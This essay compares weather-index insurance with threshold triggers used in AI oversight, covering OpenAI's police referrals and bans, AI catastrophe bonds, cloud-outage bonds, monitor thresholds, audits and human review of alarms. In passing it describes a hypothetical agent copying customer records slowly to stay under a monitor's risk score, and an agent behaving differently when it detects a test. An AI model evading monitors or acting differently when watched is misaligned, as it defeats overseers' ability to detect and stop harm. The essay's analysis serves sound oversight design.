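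Two cases from 2026 show the range. In Florida, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to a USA Today story retold in 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). The woman had kept screenshots of threatening messages he had sent her directly. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and making written death threats, and received eight years of probation. Nobody can know whether he would have killed her, but the alarm concerned a real victim, and her screenshots were evidence from outside the chat.

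The other case is disputed. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI's report reached Brazil through the FBI. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The alarm may have saved the boy's life if the accusation is true, but otherwise it led to a man being needlessly detained and separated from his son.

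In both cases the investigators reportedly received only the user's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies matter for judging intent, because a violent sentence reads differently if the chatbot had just suggested writing a scene for a thriller than if it had urged the user to get help and the user refused.

OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026 and credits them with helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo points out, the company did not give the number of arrests, the total for any earlier quarter or the number of conversations behind the figure. Even a list of outcomes would be hard to interpret. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the referral may have prevented one or there may never have been a plan. Early livestock payouts are hard to interpret for the same reason.

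OpenAI reports far more often when the evidence is an image. It made 126,597 reports to the US tip line for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*, roughly 300 times as many per quarter as its reports of possible violence. This is probably partly because software can match a file against known abuse material but can't identify an intention that way. An abuse image is also much of the harm itself, so detecting the image is close to detecting the harm.

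Wrongful bans are even less visible than wrongful reports. Users can appeal, and OpenAI says it reviews the appeals, but its policy statement does not give the number of bans it has reversed. *OpenAI Bans Plus Subscriber for "Cyber Abuse" With No In-App Warning* describes a customer who had used ChatGPT daily for work and development projects. OpenAI's four warning emails went to a spam folder, and the customer learned of the permanent ban when trying to log in. This is only the customer's side, and nobody has confirmed that the ban was a mistake.

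OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. According to Rijo, the company has not committed to including how many accounts it bans or how many chats ChatGPT ends.

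## How far does the experience of index insurance apply to AI?

The comparison so far has mostly been an analogy between two separate fields. The fields overlap in proposals to insure losses caused by AI, and some of these proposals would base payouts on a measurement. Insurers have not agreed on what to measure, and their reasons help show which findings about rainfall policies also apply to oversight triggers.

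### Bonds against an AI disaster

Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds for AI developers in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). A developer would pay investors a yearly fee, and if its AI caused a defined catastrophe, some or all of the investors' money would go towards the damage. Reti and Weil consider three triggers for this payout.

| Trigger | When the bond pays | Main weakness |
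|---|---|---|
| Court decision | A court awards damages | Victims may wait years |
| Parametric | A measurable event occurs, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own | It is hard to say which events reliably indicate a catastrophe |
| Industry losses | AI losses across all companies pass a set total | Careless developers share the cost of their failures with careful ones |

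Bonds that insure against natural disasters involve a similar trade-off. According to *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026), sponsors tend to prefer triggers based on their actual losses, which minimise basis risk, while parametric triggers are more transparent.

Reti and Weil suggest combining a parametric trigger with a court decision. A specified technical failure would move the money into escrow, where it would stay until a court confirmed that the developer was liable. A false alarm would then tie up the investors' money only temporarily. But the court could not correct a miss. If a chatbot persuaded thousands of people to stop taking their medicine, and the contract covered only AI systems that seize resources, no money would be in escrow when the court ruled. Even when the technical trigger worked, victims would have to wait for the slower of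 the two conditions, as poor countries did with the pandemic bonds.

The proposal estimates that investors would lose 2 percent of their money a year on average, and sets the developer's yearly payment at

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the investors' money

That is a premium multiple of 5 to 7, compared with about 2.7 for Jamaica's latest bond. Investors would want a high return partly because an AI disaster would probably also lower AI share prices, whereas a hurricane has little effect on the stock market. Because payouts would be rare, the bond could still pass Clarke's test if it paid in more than about one in seven of the catastrophes it was meant to cover. But the 2 percent is an estimate that isn't based on any record of losses.

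If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would hold $350 million to $500 million. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, consider an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage. Even if the trigger worked perfectly, the bonds would cover at most 0.5 percent of that damage. Reti and Weil expect the market to grow to as much as $5 billion, which would cover 5 percent of the damage.

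A related proposal, the AI risk bond, would let each developer define the event that triggers a payout. Its designers argue that nobody can list every harmful behaviour in advance. Investors lose their money when the bond pays out, so a narrow definition that misses most harm makes the bond safer for them, and they would probably accept a lower return. The designers expect the opposite, that investors will demand a higher return if a definition is too weak. The people who would suffer the harm that a definition misses do not take part in the negotiation.

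### Why insurers have no accepted trigger

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found no public product that covers the combined losses if one widely used model fails and many insured companies claim at once. The gap is serious because three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues.

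A catastrophe bond could in principle fill the gap, but Leung and colleagues conclude that nobody has issued one because there is no accepted parametric trigger. A bond could pay when a provider has an outage, withdraws a faulty update or publishes a report on a failure, but these triggers may not closely match the insured losses. For example, a provider might withdraw an update within an hour because it made a chatbot irritating, which would cost customers almost nothing. Another update might cause a bank's software to reject thousands of sound loan applications for months without anyone noticing or withdrawing it.

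Hurricanes are easier to insure than AI model failures because they start outside the insured economy and their air pressure gives a rough measure of how destructive they are. Leung and colleagues point out that a model failure has no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity.

Their conclusion is based on public documents and reasoning about how such losses would arise. Nobody has published the claims data needed to calculate how closely outages or withdrawn updates track losses, so the match could be closer than they fear. But investors and insurers would have to agree on a price before they had that data.

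### A bond for cloud outages

Insurers have solved an easier version of the problem. Hannover Re, a German company that insures other insurers, sponsors a parametric bond called Cumulus Re against long failures of cloud computing services. The first issue raised $13.75 million in April 2024 (Geneva Association, 2026), and the third raised $35 million (Parametrix, *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger*, 2026). Parametrix, which monitors cloud services, helped design the trigger and calculates whether the bond should pay. The third bond covers sustained downtime at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud in certain American and European regions. It sorts the regions into three tiers, each with its own payout formula.

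An Amazon outage on 20 October 2025 showed what the bond does not cover. It lasted almost 15 hours, but the bond reportedly requires 24, according to Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025). The trigger also depends on the outage's severity. Parametrix told Artemis that the affected services were completely unavailable for only about two and a half hours, and that recovery work then greatly reduced the impact for more than half of the users in the region. Some customers may still have been without service for over 12 hours. The bond paid nothing in its first two years.

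Parametrix says that its ordinary outage policies paid customers within days of the Amazon failure. Those payments and the bond's non-payment can both be correct, because the ordinary policies protect businesses that lose a day's trade, while the bond protects Hannover Re if many insurers have to pay claims at once. As with Jamaica's bond after Beryl, whether the non-payment was a miss depends on the target outcome.

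An outage is a good index because it is closely tied to the loss. An online shop cannot sell anything while its website is down, and an outside company can measure the downtime. Parametrix also has records of thousands of earlier outages. Even so, parametric cover is unusual in this market. Of the fourteen cyber catastrophe bonds that Artemis lists, only the three Cumulus Re issues use a parametric trigger. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025) describes a $300 million bond, sponsored by the insurer Beazley in December 2025, that pays according to actual losses. It is more than eight times the size of the largest Cumulus Re bond.

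Parametrix also monitors AI services such as ChatGPT and suggests that insurers could use the data for outage cover. Such cover might be useful to a company whose customer service depends on a chatbot. But an outage index would miss the damage from a model that stays fully available while giving wrong answers all day.

### Measures that people and models can change

A rainfall policy does not change the rain, so economists can test it on old weather records. Testing an AI trigger on past records is less reliable, because developers, users and AI agents might have behaved differently if the trigger had been in place.

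This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart argued in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. People now usually say, more simply, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The measure can fail because somebody deliberately keeps it below the trigger. A developer might stop a training run just below 10²⁵ operations to avoid the EU's stricter rules. The database agent from earlier sections might copy customer records slowly enough to keep its risk score under 80, if its training had rewarded it for finishing tasks without being locked out.

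An index can also fail when no one intends to deceive. Suppose a safety test passes a dangerous model one time in ten. The developer adjusts a model that fails, tests it again, and releases it as soon as it passes. If the adjustments make no real difference and the results are independent, a dangerous model has a 65 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even though the test's error rate on each attempt is still 10 percent.

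Insurance has similar problems, as in the alleged tampering with rain gauges in Colorado, but the incentives differ. A farmer with a rainfall policy gains when the trigger fires needlessly, and the insurer, who pays the claim, has good reason to inspect the gauge. A developer usually gains when an oversight trigger fails to fire, and the resulting harm may fall on people who have never heard of the trigger and so have no reason to investigate.

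Adaptation can also be welcome. Reti and Weil want an independent score of each developer's safety practices, which they call a Catastrophic Risk Index, to determine part of what the developer pays for its bond, so that developers have a reason to change their behaviour. Everyone gains if developers improve their scores by fixing real weaknesses, but if it is easier to write better documents for the auditor, the price of the bond will fall while the danger stays the same. We cannot tell in advance which will happen, so a miss rate measured before a trigger takes effect is likely to be optimistic and needs measuring again afterwards.

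### Money before the harvest fails

Most index insurance pays after a loss, while AI oversight is often meant to act before one. When it prevents the harm, the trigger can look like a false alarm, as with OpenAI's reports to the police.

Aid agencies face a similar problem when they send money before a drought causes damage. African Risk Capacity, the agency behind Malawi's disputed drought policy, has tested an early-payment policy in Malawi and Zambia. *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity* (Poole, Anand and colleagues, 2024) describes it as paying up to $6 million when the agency's model predicts serious losses. Families could use the help to replant quickly after a dry spell, and might then not have to sell animals or tools to buy food.

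The pilot relied less on weather forecasts than this description suggests. According to the Intra-ACP Disaster Risk Reduction Programme's *Enabling Early Drought Response Through Anticipatory Insurance*, the pilot's trigger was a shortage of rain early in the season, and the agency is still working on adding seasonal forecasts. The model therefore predicted a poor harvest from a rain shortage that had already happened. Even so, in the 2023–24 season the agency finished its early calculation of losses by March, three months before the season ended.

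The policy paid nothing in its first year and $311,000 for Malawi in 2024–25. One payout is too few to tell how often the scheme acts unnecessarily, and the case for early payment still depends mainly on models. In Poole and colleagues' economic model, countries gain if they could not otherwise obtain forecasts or pay for early action, but may gain little if they can already do both.

Such a scheme can be worth running even if it acts in vain more often than not. Suppose seed for replanting costs $20 a family and saves $60 of food if a drought comes, and nothing otherwise. Sending it makes sense whenever the chance of drought is above one in three. If an agency sends seed ten times when the chance is 40 percent, it should expect no drought in six of them. For each family, the ten rounds cost $200 and save an average of $240. An auditor who counted only the six wasted rounds might cancel a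 useful programme.

The sum depends on the seed arriving in time and growing. Poole and colleagues list many ways early aid can fail after a correct alarm, including poor lists of the families who need help, delays in buying supplies, and replanted crops that do badly. AI alarms have the same weakness. A monitor may correctly identify a theft in progress, but the warning is useless if it goes to an employee who is asleep or has no authority to cut off the agent's access.

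Drought aid is easier to study than AI oversight in one respect. Distributing seed does not change the rainfall, so an agency can check later whether the drought came and count the times it acted unnecessarily. When an AI agent is stopped, the evaluator can't see what it would have done next.

A company can partly check an alarm about an AI agent by a method no weather agency has. It can copy the agent, restore the files and messages the agent was working with, and let the copy continue in a closed environment. If the agent was suspected of leaking a database and the copy sends that database to a fake outside address, the alarm was probably right. However, the copy may take a different path by chance or behave differently if it detects that it is in a test. The method also works only for software, so it can't check whether a person whom OpenAI reported to the police would have caused harm.

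### Few losses to learn from

Insurers can consult decades of rainfall records, but they have very little information about AI losses. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls this the core challenge of insuring AI. Leung and colleagues found that none of the specialised AI insurance products in their study had a published record of how its claims developed, and that two of the main sellers had offered AI cover for less than two years.

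Public incident reports help only a little. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents between 2024 and 2026. Seven insurance products covered model drift, in which a model gets worse because the world no longer resembles its training data, but the study recorded no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. These figures suggest that insurers have not been choosing what to cover by counting incidents. Cover for drift may still be useful, since drift may cause losses that nobody reports.

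Waiting for more data will not solve the problem for rare disasters. If a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in ten years is 82 percent. If the annual risk is 0.5 percent, that chance is 95 percent. Investors would therefore learn little from ten quiet years about which figure was right. The technology would also have changed greatly by then. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year, and they expect models based on past losses to lag behind.

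But a long weather record is less informative than it looks, because farming changes, as it had in Malawi. Trout and colleagues also propose that insurers could set prices using performance tests instead of loss records, much as cyber insurers can learn from experts paid to break into a client's systems. Unlike loss records, tests provide new evidence about each new model.

But a test score is also an index, and it can mislead, as the virology scores did. Insurers would need data on some real losses to establish how scores relate to losses.

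The shortage of data also applies mainly to rare harms. A classifier that checks a million conversations a day may produce more alarms in that day than a rainfall policy would produce payouts in a century. If its owner finds out which alarms were correct, estimates for common harms could soon be more precise than any in crop insurance.

### Harm that money cannot repair

A payout can replace a cow or a roof, but it cannot bring back someone killed in an attack that an AI model made possible. Trout and colleagues mention warnings from some experts that humans could lose control of advanced AI and become extinct, which would leave no one to receive a payout.

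This objection is stronger against AI catastrophe bonds than against oversight triggers. A bond can support bereaved families, as life insurance does, but it does not undo their loss. An oversight trigger is supposed to prevent the death, so it doesn't matter whether money could make up for it.

The objection does affect the arithmetic. Under the rule from the previous section, an action is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds N / (N + M), where M is the harm that a correct firing prevents. Applying the rule requires a value for M. Governments put a money value on reducing the risk of death when they set budgets for road safety, but doing the same for extinction is much harder. If M is almost unlimited, the required chance falls to almost zero, and the rule would justify shutting down nearly anything on the slightest suspicion. A designer then needs some other limit, such as the number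 of needless shutdowns a company or a country will tolerate.

An extremely cautious farmer should refuse an index policy because she might lose both her crop and the premium. This result from insurance is also weaker when the harm is irreversible. The cost of running a safeguard against mass deaths is trivial compared with the disaster, so the worst case is almost equally bad with or without it, and the most cautious person might well want the safeguard. The argument for refusing becomes strong again only if people take greater risks because they trust the safeguard, as Angela did when having drought insurance encouraged her to borrow.

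### Who pays for a miss

A farmer who no longer trusts a rainfall policy can stop buying it, but people who live near a power station that an AI-assisted attack might disable cannot opt out of the developer's threshold. Most of them will never know what it is.

The developer may not bear the full loss from setting the trigger badly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes companies as judgment-proof when they have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. A company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can lose at most $10 billion. If it considers only its own losses, it will spend too little on preventing such a disaster.

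Index insurance has some of this problem too, since insurers also lose little when the index misses a loss. Welfare recipients could not opt out of Robodebt either. The difference is mainly one of degree, but it makes low demand, which is an imperfect warning sign in insurance, almost useless as a warning about oversight triggers.

Insurance might also correct an AI developer's incentives. An insurer that has to pay for a developer's disasters has reason to inspect the developer's safety practices, and to charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. But an insured developer may take less care because somebody else will pay. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that the benefit can outweigh this drawback for catastrophic risks. He thinks this would probably require a law obliging the leading developers to buy cover, preferably from a specialised insurer that they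 own together.

A parametric trigger would weaken the argument that insurance makes AI safer. An insurer that covers actual damage loses money whenever the damage occurs, so it has a reason to look for dangers that the usual tests don't detect. Under a parametric policy, the insurer loses money only when the index crosses its threshold, so a disaster that doesn't push the index that far costs it nothing. For insurance to make AI safer, somebody has to examine actual losses.

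Trout, Koyejo and colleagues point out that governments usually end up helping after a large disaster, whatever the contracts require. They suggest using American nuclear law as a model. Under that law, insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also recommends preparing a similar scheme, and having licensed independent organisations check AI systems. AI developers would jointly pay for actual damage above the insurers' limit, so each would have a financial reason to worry about dangers that a competitor's thresholds had missed.

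### Which insurance results survive

The differences between weather and AI affect some findings from insurance much more than others. The judgments in this table are inferences, because nobody has repeated the insurance studies on AI triggers.

| Result from insurance | Does it hold for AI triggers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A miss rate means nothing until somebody chooses the target outcome | Yes | The definition does not depend on what the index measures |
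| A high correlation can hide the worst miss | Yes | Correlation ignores how much each error costs |
| A cliff edge or a slow condition can defeat an accurate index | Yes | Both come from the rule and not from the weather |
| Old records show what a new trigger would have done | With changes | Behaviour may shift once the trigger exists, so the evaluator has to measure again |
| A loss record shows which firings were needless | With changes | The action may have prevented the loss, so the evaluator has to estimate what would have happened |
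| Cover is worthless above a certain price | With changes | Prevented damage replaces the payout, and needless firings do harm |
| The most cautious person should refuse | Mostly no | The cost of a safeguard is tiny beside an irreversible disaster |
| Misses and needless payouts cancel out across a portfolio | No, if many customers use one model | A single fault can cause the same error everywhere at once |
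| Low demand can warn of a poor product | No | The people at risk are often not the customers |

The results from index insurance that also apply to AI follow from definitions or arithmetic. The others depend on facts about rain or farmers, such as that a contract cannot change the weather or that a dissatisfied customer can leave.

The error rates of the Kenyan livestock index cannot be used to estimate how often a biology threshold or a violence classifier is wrong. To find that out, someone would have to do what the researchers in Kenya did and record the harm separately from the index, including when the trigger did not fire.

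## How can the mismatch be reduced, and what does each remedy cost?

Designers can measure something closer to the harm, make the action less abrupt, add a second check, or accept the error and share the resulting losses. Each remedy reduces some of an index's advantages, usually its low cost, speed or resistance to tampering.

### Measuring closer to the harm

An area-yield policy pays according to the average harvest in a zone, so it covers losses from pests and floods as well as drought. In a smaller zone, the average tracks each farm's harvest more closely, but farmers can also more easily work together to lower it.

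Shenoy and Korb, in *The Market Potential for Area–Yield Crop Insurance*, estimate that area-yield insurance for maize in Ghana could match a weather policy only if each zone were at most about 34 km square, with roughly 5,000 maize-growing households. In a zone 80 km square, the average yield gives almost no information about any one part of it. They think that 5,000 households would struggle to manipulate an index together. Their figures come from a model fitted to six years of district harvests, and no insurer has tested them in a trial. Somebody would also have to measure the harvest in every zone.

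The AI counterpart is to set a separate threshold for each customer or task. In the test of Epic's sepsis alerts, each of four US health systems had a different threshold score. But each threshold is then based on fewer past cases.

Designers can also combine several signals, but the result depends heavily on how they combine them. Suppose two drought indices have independent errors, and each misses 40 percent of crop failures and fires in 10 percent of good years.

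| Rule | Crop failures missed | Good years with a payment |
|---|---|---|
| One index alone | 40% | 10% |
| Pay if either fires | 16% | 19% |
| Pay only if both fire | 64% | 1% |

The actual gains are smaller because errors are rarely independent. For example, the same clouds can spoil two satellite indices. *An Audit Rule to Protect Farmers in Case an Insurance Index Fails*, from the MRR Innovation Lab at the University of California, Davis, reports that a combined index performed well overall but would still miss an estimated 13 percent of severe losses.

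Anthropic's staged classifiers work like the last row of the table. The second stage cannot catch anything the first-stage probe missed, so the probe's threshold has to be low.

### Indices that a computer learns

A computer can search past records for the combination of measurements that best predicts losses. But it may overfit, finding a pattern that exists only in those records. Suppose the harvest failed in three of the past nine years. An index that has nothing to do with crops, but also fires in three of the nine, has a 1 in 84 chance of matching the failures perfectly. A program that tried 200 such indices would have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match.

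The usual defence is to hold back some years and test the index on them. Splitting nine years of records this way leaves too few either to build the index or to test it.

*Improving the quality of index insurance with a satellite-based conditional audit contract* (Flatnes, Carter and Mercovich, 2018) uses a simpler statistical model to predict rice yields in Tanzania from satellite measurements of plant growth. The data consist of 74 records, each giving the average yield of one zone in one year. The model identified most bad years, wrongly predicting a high yield for only three of the 25 records with losses above 5 percent. But it never predicted a loss above 20 percent, even for the four records with losses above 25 percent. One possible reason is that a rice plant short of water stops producing grain before its leaves suffer, so a ruined crop can still look green from space. Flatnes and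 colleagues also chose the version of the model that best fitted these 74 records, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

More flexible methods can make the payment rule harder to understand. *Monopoly Pricing of Weather Index Insurance* (2025) uses neural networks to find the most profitable contract for an insurer with no competitors. The resulting payment rules for index and indemnity insurance had similar shapes, but the index rule was noisier. Farmers may find it hard to trust a rule that pays different amounts for nearly identical weather.

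Sharing data would help with short records, but businesses often refuse to reveal their losses. Niakh (2026), in *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices*, tests a way round this with up to 121 German solar farms. Each farm calculates how the shared index should change to fit its own losses, and sends only that adjustment to a central computer. The index fitted better as the group grew from 50 to 121 farms. However, simple averaging favoured farms with stable weather, which need the insurance least, so Niakh recommends methods that correct for this.

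AI companies could use the same technique to train a monitor together without exchanging private logs. They have many harmless sessions to learn from but few confirmed attacks, so the monitor is most likely to overfit on the attacks, where misses do the most harm. Learning from local data is easier when the harm is more common, as it is for hospitals that tune Epic's sepsis model on their own patients.

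### Softening the threshold

A graded payment limits the effect of a small error in the index. In Skees's drought contract, the payment rises steadily from nothing at 100 mm of rain to $50,000 at 50 mm, so a 2 mm gauge error changes it by at most $2,000. If the contract paid the full $50,000 below 75 mm and nothing above, the same error could change the payment by $50,000. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* cites earlier research that found stepped payments leave less basis risk than all-or-nothing payments.

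For the same premium, a contract that also pays in moderately bad years has to pay less when the crop fails completely, which is when a poor family needs the money most.

The payment rule can also weight shortfalls more heavily than overpayments. Suppose that when a trigger fires, the loss is equally likely to be 0, 50 or 100. Under Maier and Scherer's measure, the best fixed payment is the average loss, 50, if both errors have equal weight. It rises to 75 if a squared shortfall has four times the weight of a squared overpayment.

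This raises the average payout by half, and the premium rises with it. Maier and Scherer's measure leaves out the premium, so using it to choose the level of cover can result in more cover than using Clarke's model. The larger payment also doesn't help a farmer in a year when the trigger fails to fire.

For an AI system, a graded response might run from logging an action to slowing the agent to stopping it. Suppose that stopping the database agent prevents $80,000 of damage if a theft is under way and wastes $4,000 of work if not. Slowing the agent prevents half of the damage and wastes only $200. Logging costs almost nothing, so the company always does it. The best response then depends on the chance of theft:

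| Chance of theft | If the company can only stop the agent | If it can also slow the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Log | Log |
| 0.5% to 4.8% | Log | Slow |
| 4.8% to 8.7% | Stop | Slow |
| Above 8.7% | Stop | Stop |

The middle step gives some protection against thefts that the company would otherwise ignore, and it replaces some needless stops with less disruptive delays. But the company can use the table only if it knows what chance of theft each risk score represents. Slowing the agent also doesn't prevent quick damage, such as a single command that deletes a database. A person directing the theft might also notice the slowdown and learn how close the agent is to the limit.

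OpenAI's planned responses to signs of violence are graded in this way. To find out whether the steps help, the company would need to compare their results with those of a single threshold.

### A second check for missed losses

Grading works when the index is nearly right. But if locusts eat the maize in a rainy year, no formula based on rainfall will pay out, so someone has to inspect the field to find the loss.

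Some insurers make a voluntary payment when an index has obviously failed, but farmers cannot count on one next time. MRR Innovation Lab's *Innovations in Index Insurance* recommends writing an audit rule into the contract instead:

1. Farmers tell the insurer that they have suffered a covered loss although the index did not trigger a payment.
2. If enough farmers in the zone complain, an agronomist cuts and weighs samples of the crop.
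3. If the average yield is below the level in the contract, the insurer pays every policyholder in the zone.

Flatnes and colleagues simulated such a rule using 323 Tanzanian rice farmers' recollections of their harvests from 2003 to 2012. They measured how far payouts, after the premium, fell short of those from a policy that always paid according to the zone's true yield. A score of 0 means no shortfall, and 1 means the policy is no better than having no insurance. The satellite policy scored 0.79. With audits that cost 10 percent of the sum insured, the score improved to 0.43.

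That result depends on farmers requesting an audit only when the satellite payment is too low by at least 10 percent of a normal harvest. If they request one even when it is only slightly too low, the audits can cost more than they are worth. Charging farmers for audits that find no extra loss is one way to discourage this. The simulation also makes the optimistic assumption that farmers know their zone's average yield perfectly.

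Flatnes and colleagues estimated that, at a plausible price, 36 percent of moderately risk-averse farmers would buy the satellite policy with audits. Without audits, the estimate is 22 percent in the summary and 27 percent in the main text. Only 16 percent would buy a policy that measured yields every season, because of its cost.

A larger estimate comes from Zambia, where the government has insured small farmers since 2017. IRI, a climate research institute at Columbia University, compared rainfall policies with farmers' memories of their worst years in nearly 1,000 villages. The policies alone would have covered about 30 percent of the risk farmers reported, and adding audits raised this to between 50 and 60 percent. Audits also raised total claims by about 25 percent, and farmers would have to pay for that increase through their premiums.

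IRI also tried a rule for choosing where to audit in the 2021–22 season. It selected districts where the rainfall policy paid nothing and local farm officers described conditions as much worse than usual. The rule picked 25 districts, about a fifth of the total, and about half of them had yields low enough for a payment. The audits are also an imperfect standard, because yields often varied more within a district than between districts.

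A cheaper approach is to sell separate cover for near misses. CCRIF, the Caribbean insurance pool that paid Jamaica after Hurricane Beryl, offers governments a small payment when the modelled loss is too low to trigger the main policy. Artemis reports that Haiti qualified for one after an earthquake. Belize received $53,570 after a storm in 2022, and all such payments total about $3.5 million. Both covers rely on the same loss model, so the extra cover cannot help if the model does not detect the disaster.

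Farmers with index insurance complain when they lose a crop and get no payout, but not when they get a payout they didn't need. AI companies usually have a second check for the opposite error, acting needlessly, because a ChatGPT user can appeal a needless ban. Appeals are a poor way to find misses, though, because the victim of a missed threat may never learn that there was a conversation to flag.

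Incident reports, which the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require, come closer to an audit on request, because someone can file one even when no alarm has gone off. They work as a second check only if someone must investigate them and can act on the findings. Charging for groundless reports, as Flatnes and colleagues suggest for audits, might deter an employee who has seen something alarming but cannot prove it.

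### How long can the second check take?

IRI warns that full yield results from a crop audit may arrive four to five months after the harvest. This delay can outweigh the audit's benefit.

Suppose 100 insured farms lose their crops over several years. The index alone triggers payments of $100 each to 50 of them. Audits find another 30, which cuts the misses from 50 to 20. Half of the audits find nothing to pay for, as in Zambia, so it takes 60 audits to find the 30 losses. At $10 an audit, the farmers' premiums have to rise by a total of $3,000 for the new payments and $600 for the audits.

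A $100 payment at harvest time is worth $200 to a family, because it saves them from selling animals cheaply or borrowing at high interest. Each month of delay reduces that value by $20, so after five months the payment is worth $100.

The insurer can delay every payment until the check is finished, or make the index payments immediately and add the others later. The table shows the total value to the farmers after subtracting the extra premium. Without a second check, the total is 50 × $200 = $10,000.

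| Delay | Every payment waits | Only the added payments wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12,400 | $12,400 |
| 1 month | $10,800 | $11,800 |
| 1.5 months | **$10,000** | $11,500 |
| 4 months | $6,000 | **$10,000** |
| 5 months | $4,400 | $9,400 |

The check stops being worthwhile after a month and a half if it delays every payment, or after four months if it delays only the added payments. At four months, a late payment is worth $120, which is what it costs the farmers (the $100 payment plus $20 of audits for each loss found). These calculations leave out the insurer's margin, which would shorten both limits, and the farmers' fear of a total loss, which would lengthen them.

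The limits also depend on how fast a payment loses its value. In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) measured this with a randomised trial in 438 villages in Nepal and Bangladesh. Some villages received cash within days of a flood's peak, and others received the same amount four to six weeks later. The organisers chose the recipients before the floods, so the comparison isolates the effect of delay.

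Soon after the flood, families who had received the early money scored 2.4 percent higher on a measure of diet and reported better mental health than the other families. The difference disappeared once the others had been paid. *The Earlier the Better* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern after a drought in Niger. Large early payments did more good before and during the hungry season than ordinary aid, but the advantage did not last, and the payments had no discernible effect on how people made their living.

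By contrast, African Risk Capacity's *Food Security & Risk Management* cites an analysis in which aid within three months of harvest protects nearly $1,300 of economic gains per household. The trials are better evidence than this estimate, which comes from an insurer that sells fast payouts. But the flood payments in the trials were small ($115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh), and a larger sum might prevent a family from selling its land. If a payment in the example lost $10 a month instead of $20, both limits would double, to three and eight months.

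A company that adds human review to an AI monitor must decide whether to pause the agent during the review. Suppose an agent needs 40 minutes to steal a set of data and a reviewer needs 30 minutes to check the alert. If the agent keeps running, three quarters of the data will be gone by the time the review ends. If the monitor pauses the agent first, a harmless agent loses half an hour. Pausing first is better when the pause is easy to undo and the damage is not. Review should usually come before a report to the police, because OpenAI cannot undo a police visit.

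### Do reviewers correct an alarm or follow it?

A review helps only if the reviewer can tell a good alarm from a bad one. Citing earlier research, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people who oversee AI systems can miss wrong outputs, fail to step in effectively, and add their own errors and biases. They also warn of an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but has no real power to do so. In their view, researchers do not yet understand what makes oversight effective.

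The benefit of review depends heavily on the reviewer. The classifier from an earlier section raised 5,090 alarms, of which 90 were right. The first reviewer below approves 90 percent of all alarms, without telling right ones from false ones. The second rejects 90 percent of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10 percent of the right ones.

| | Follows the alarm | Examines the case |
|---|---|---|
| Right alarms approved | 81 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
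| False alarms approved | 4,500 of 5,000 | 500 of 5,000 |
| Share of approved alarms that are right | 1.8% | 14% |
| Share of all alarms approved | 90% | 11% |

Both reviewers turn nine right alarms into misses, but only the second provides any benefit in exchange. A company can often identify the first kind of reviewer from the approval rate in the last row, since a reviewer shouldn't approve 90 percent of alarms when only 2 percent are right. It could also slip cases with known answers into the queue and count how many each reviewer gets right. At five minutes a case, examining all 5,090 alarms would take 424 hours, and a company that allows much less time will probably get the first kind of review.

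Reviewers sometimes wrongly overrule alarms, as when OpenAI's staff decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Their standard for reporting was too narrow, so more careful reading might not have changed the result.

Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight for this reason. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI system's report on one patient, a system designer might watch for errors that build up over many patients, and a compliance officer might order retraining in response to patients' complaints. The second and third layers, which Robodebt lacked in any effective form, can reveal faults that no one reviewing single alarms would see.

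### Sharing the error that remains

Policyholders can pool the remaining mismatch. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, the standard deviation of the yearly mismatch was between 0.118 and 0.589 of the premium on a single contract, but only 0.041 across 100 contracts. Policyholders get this benefit only if they agree to compensate one another.

In *Peer-to-Peer Basis Risk Management for Renewable Production Parametric Insurance* (2025), Niakh, Bassière and colleagues designed such an agreement for solar farms whose output falls short of the forecast. An index policy pays first. The farms then add up their remaining errors and divide the total, with a larger share for farms whose losses vary more. Suppose one farm's payout is $30,000 too small and two others are overpaid by $10,000 and $5,000, which leaves a net shortfall of $15,000. If the three farms' losses are equally variable, each farm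 ends up $5,000 short, so the two overpaid farms pay the third a total of $25,000.

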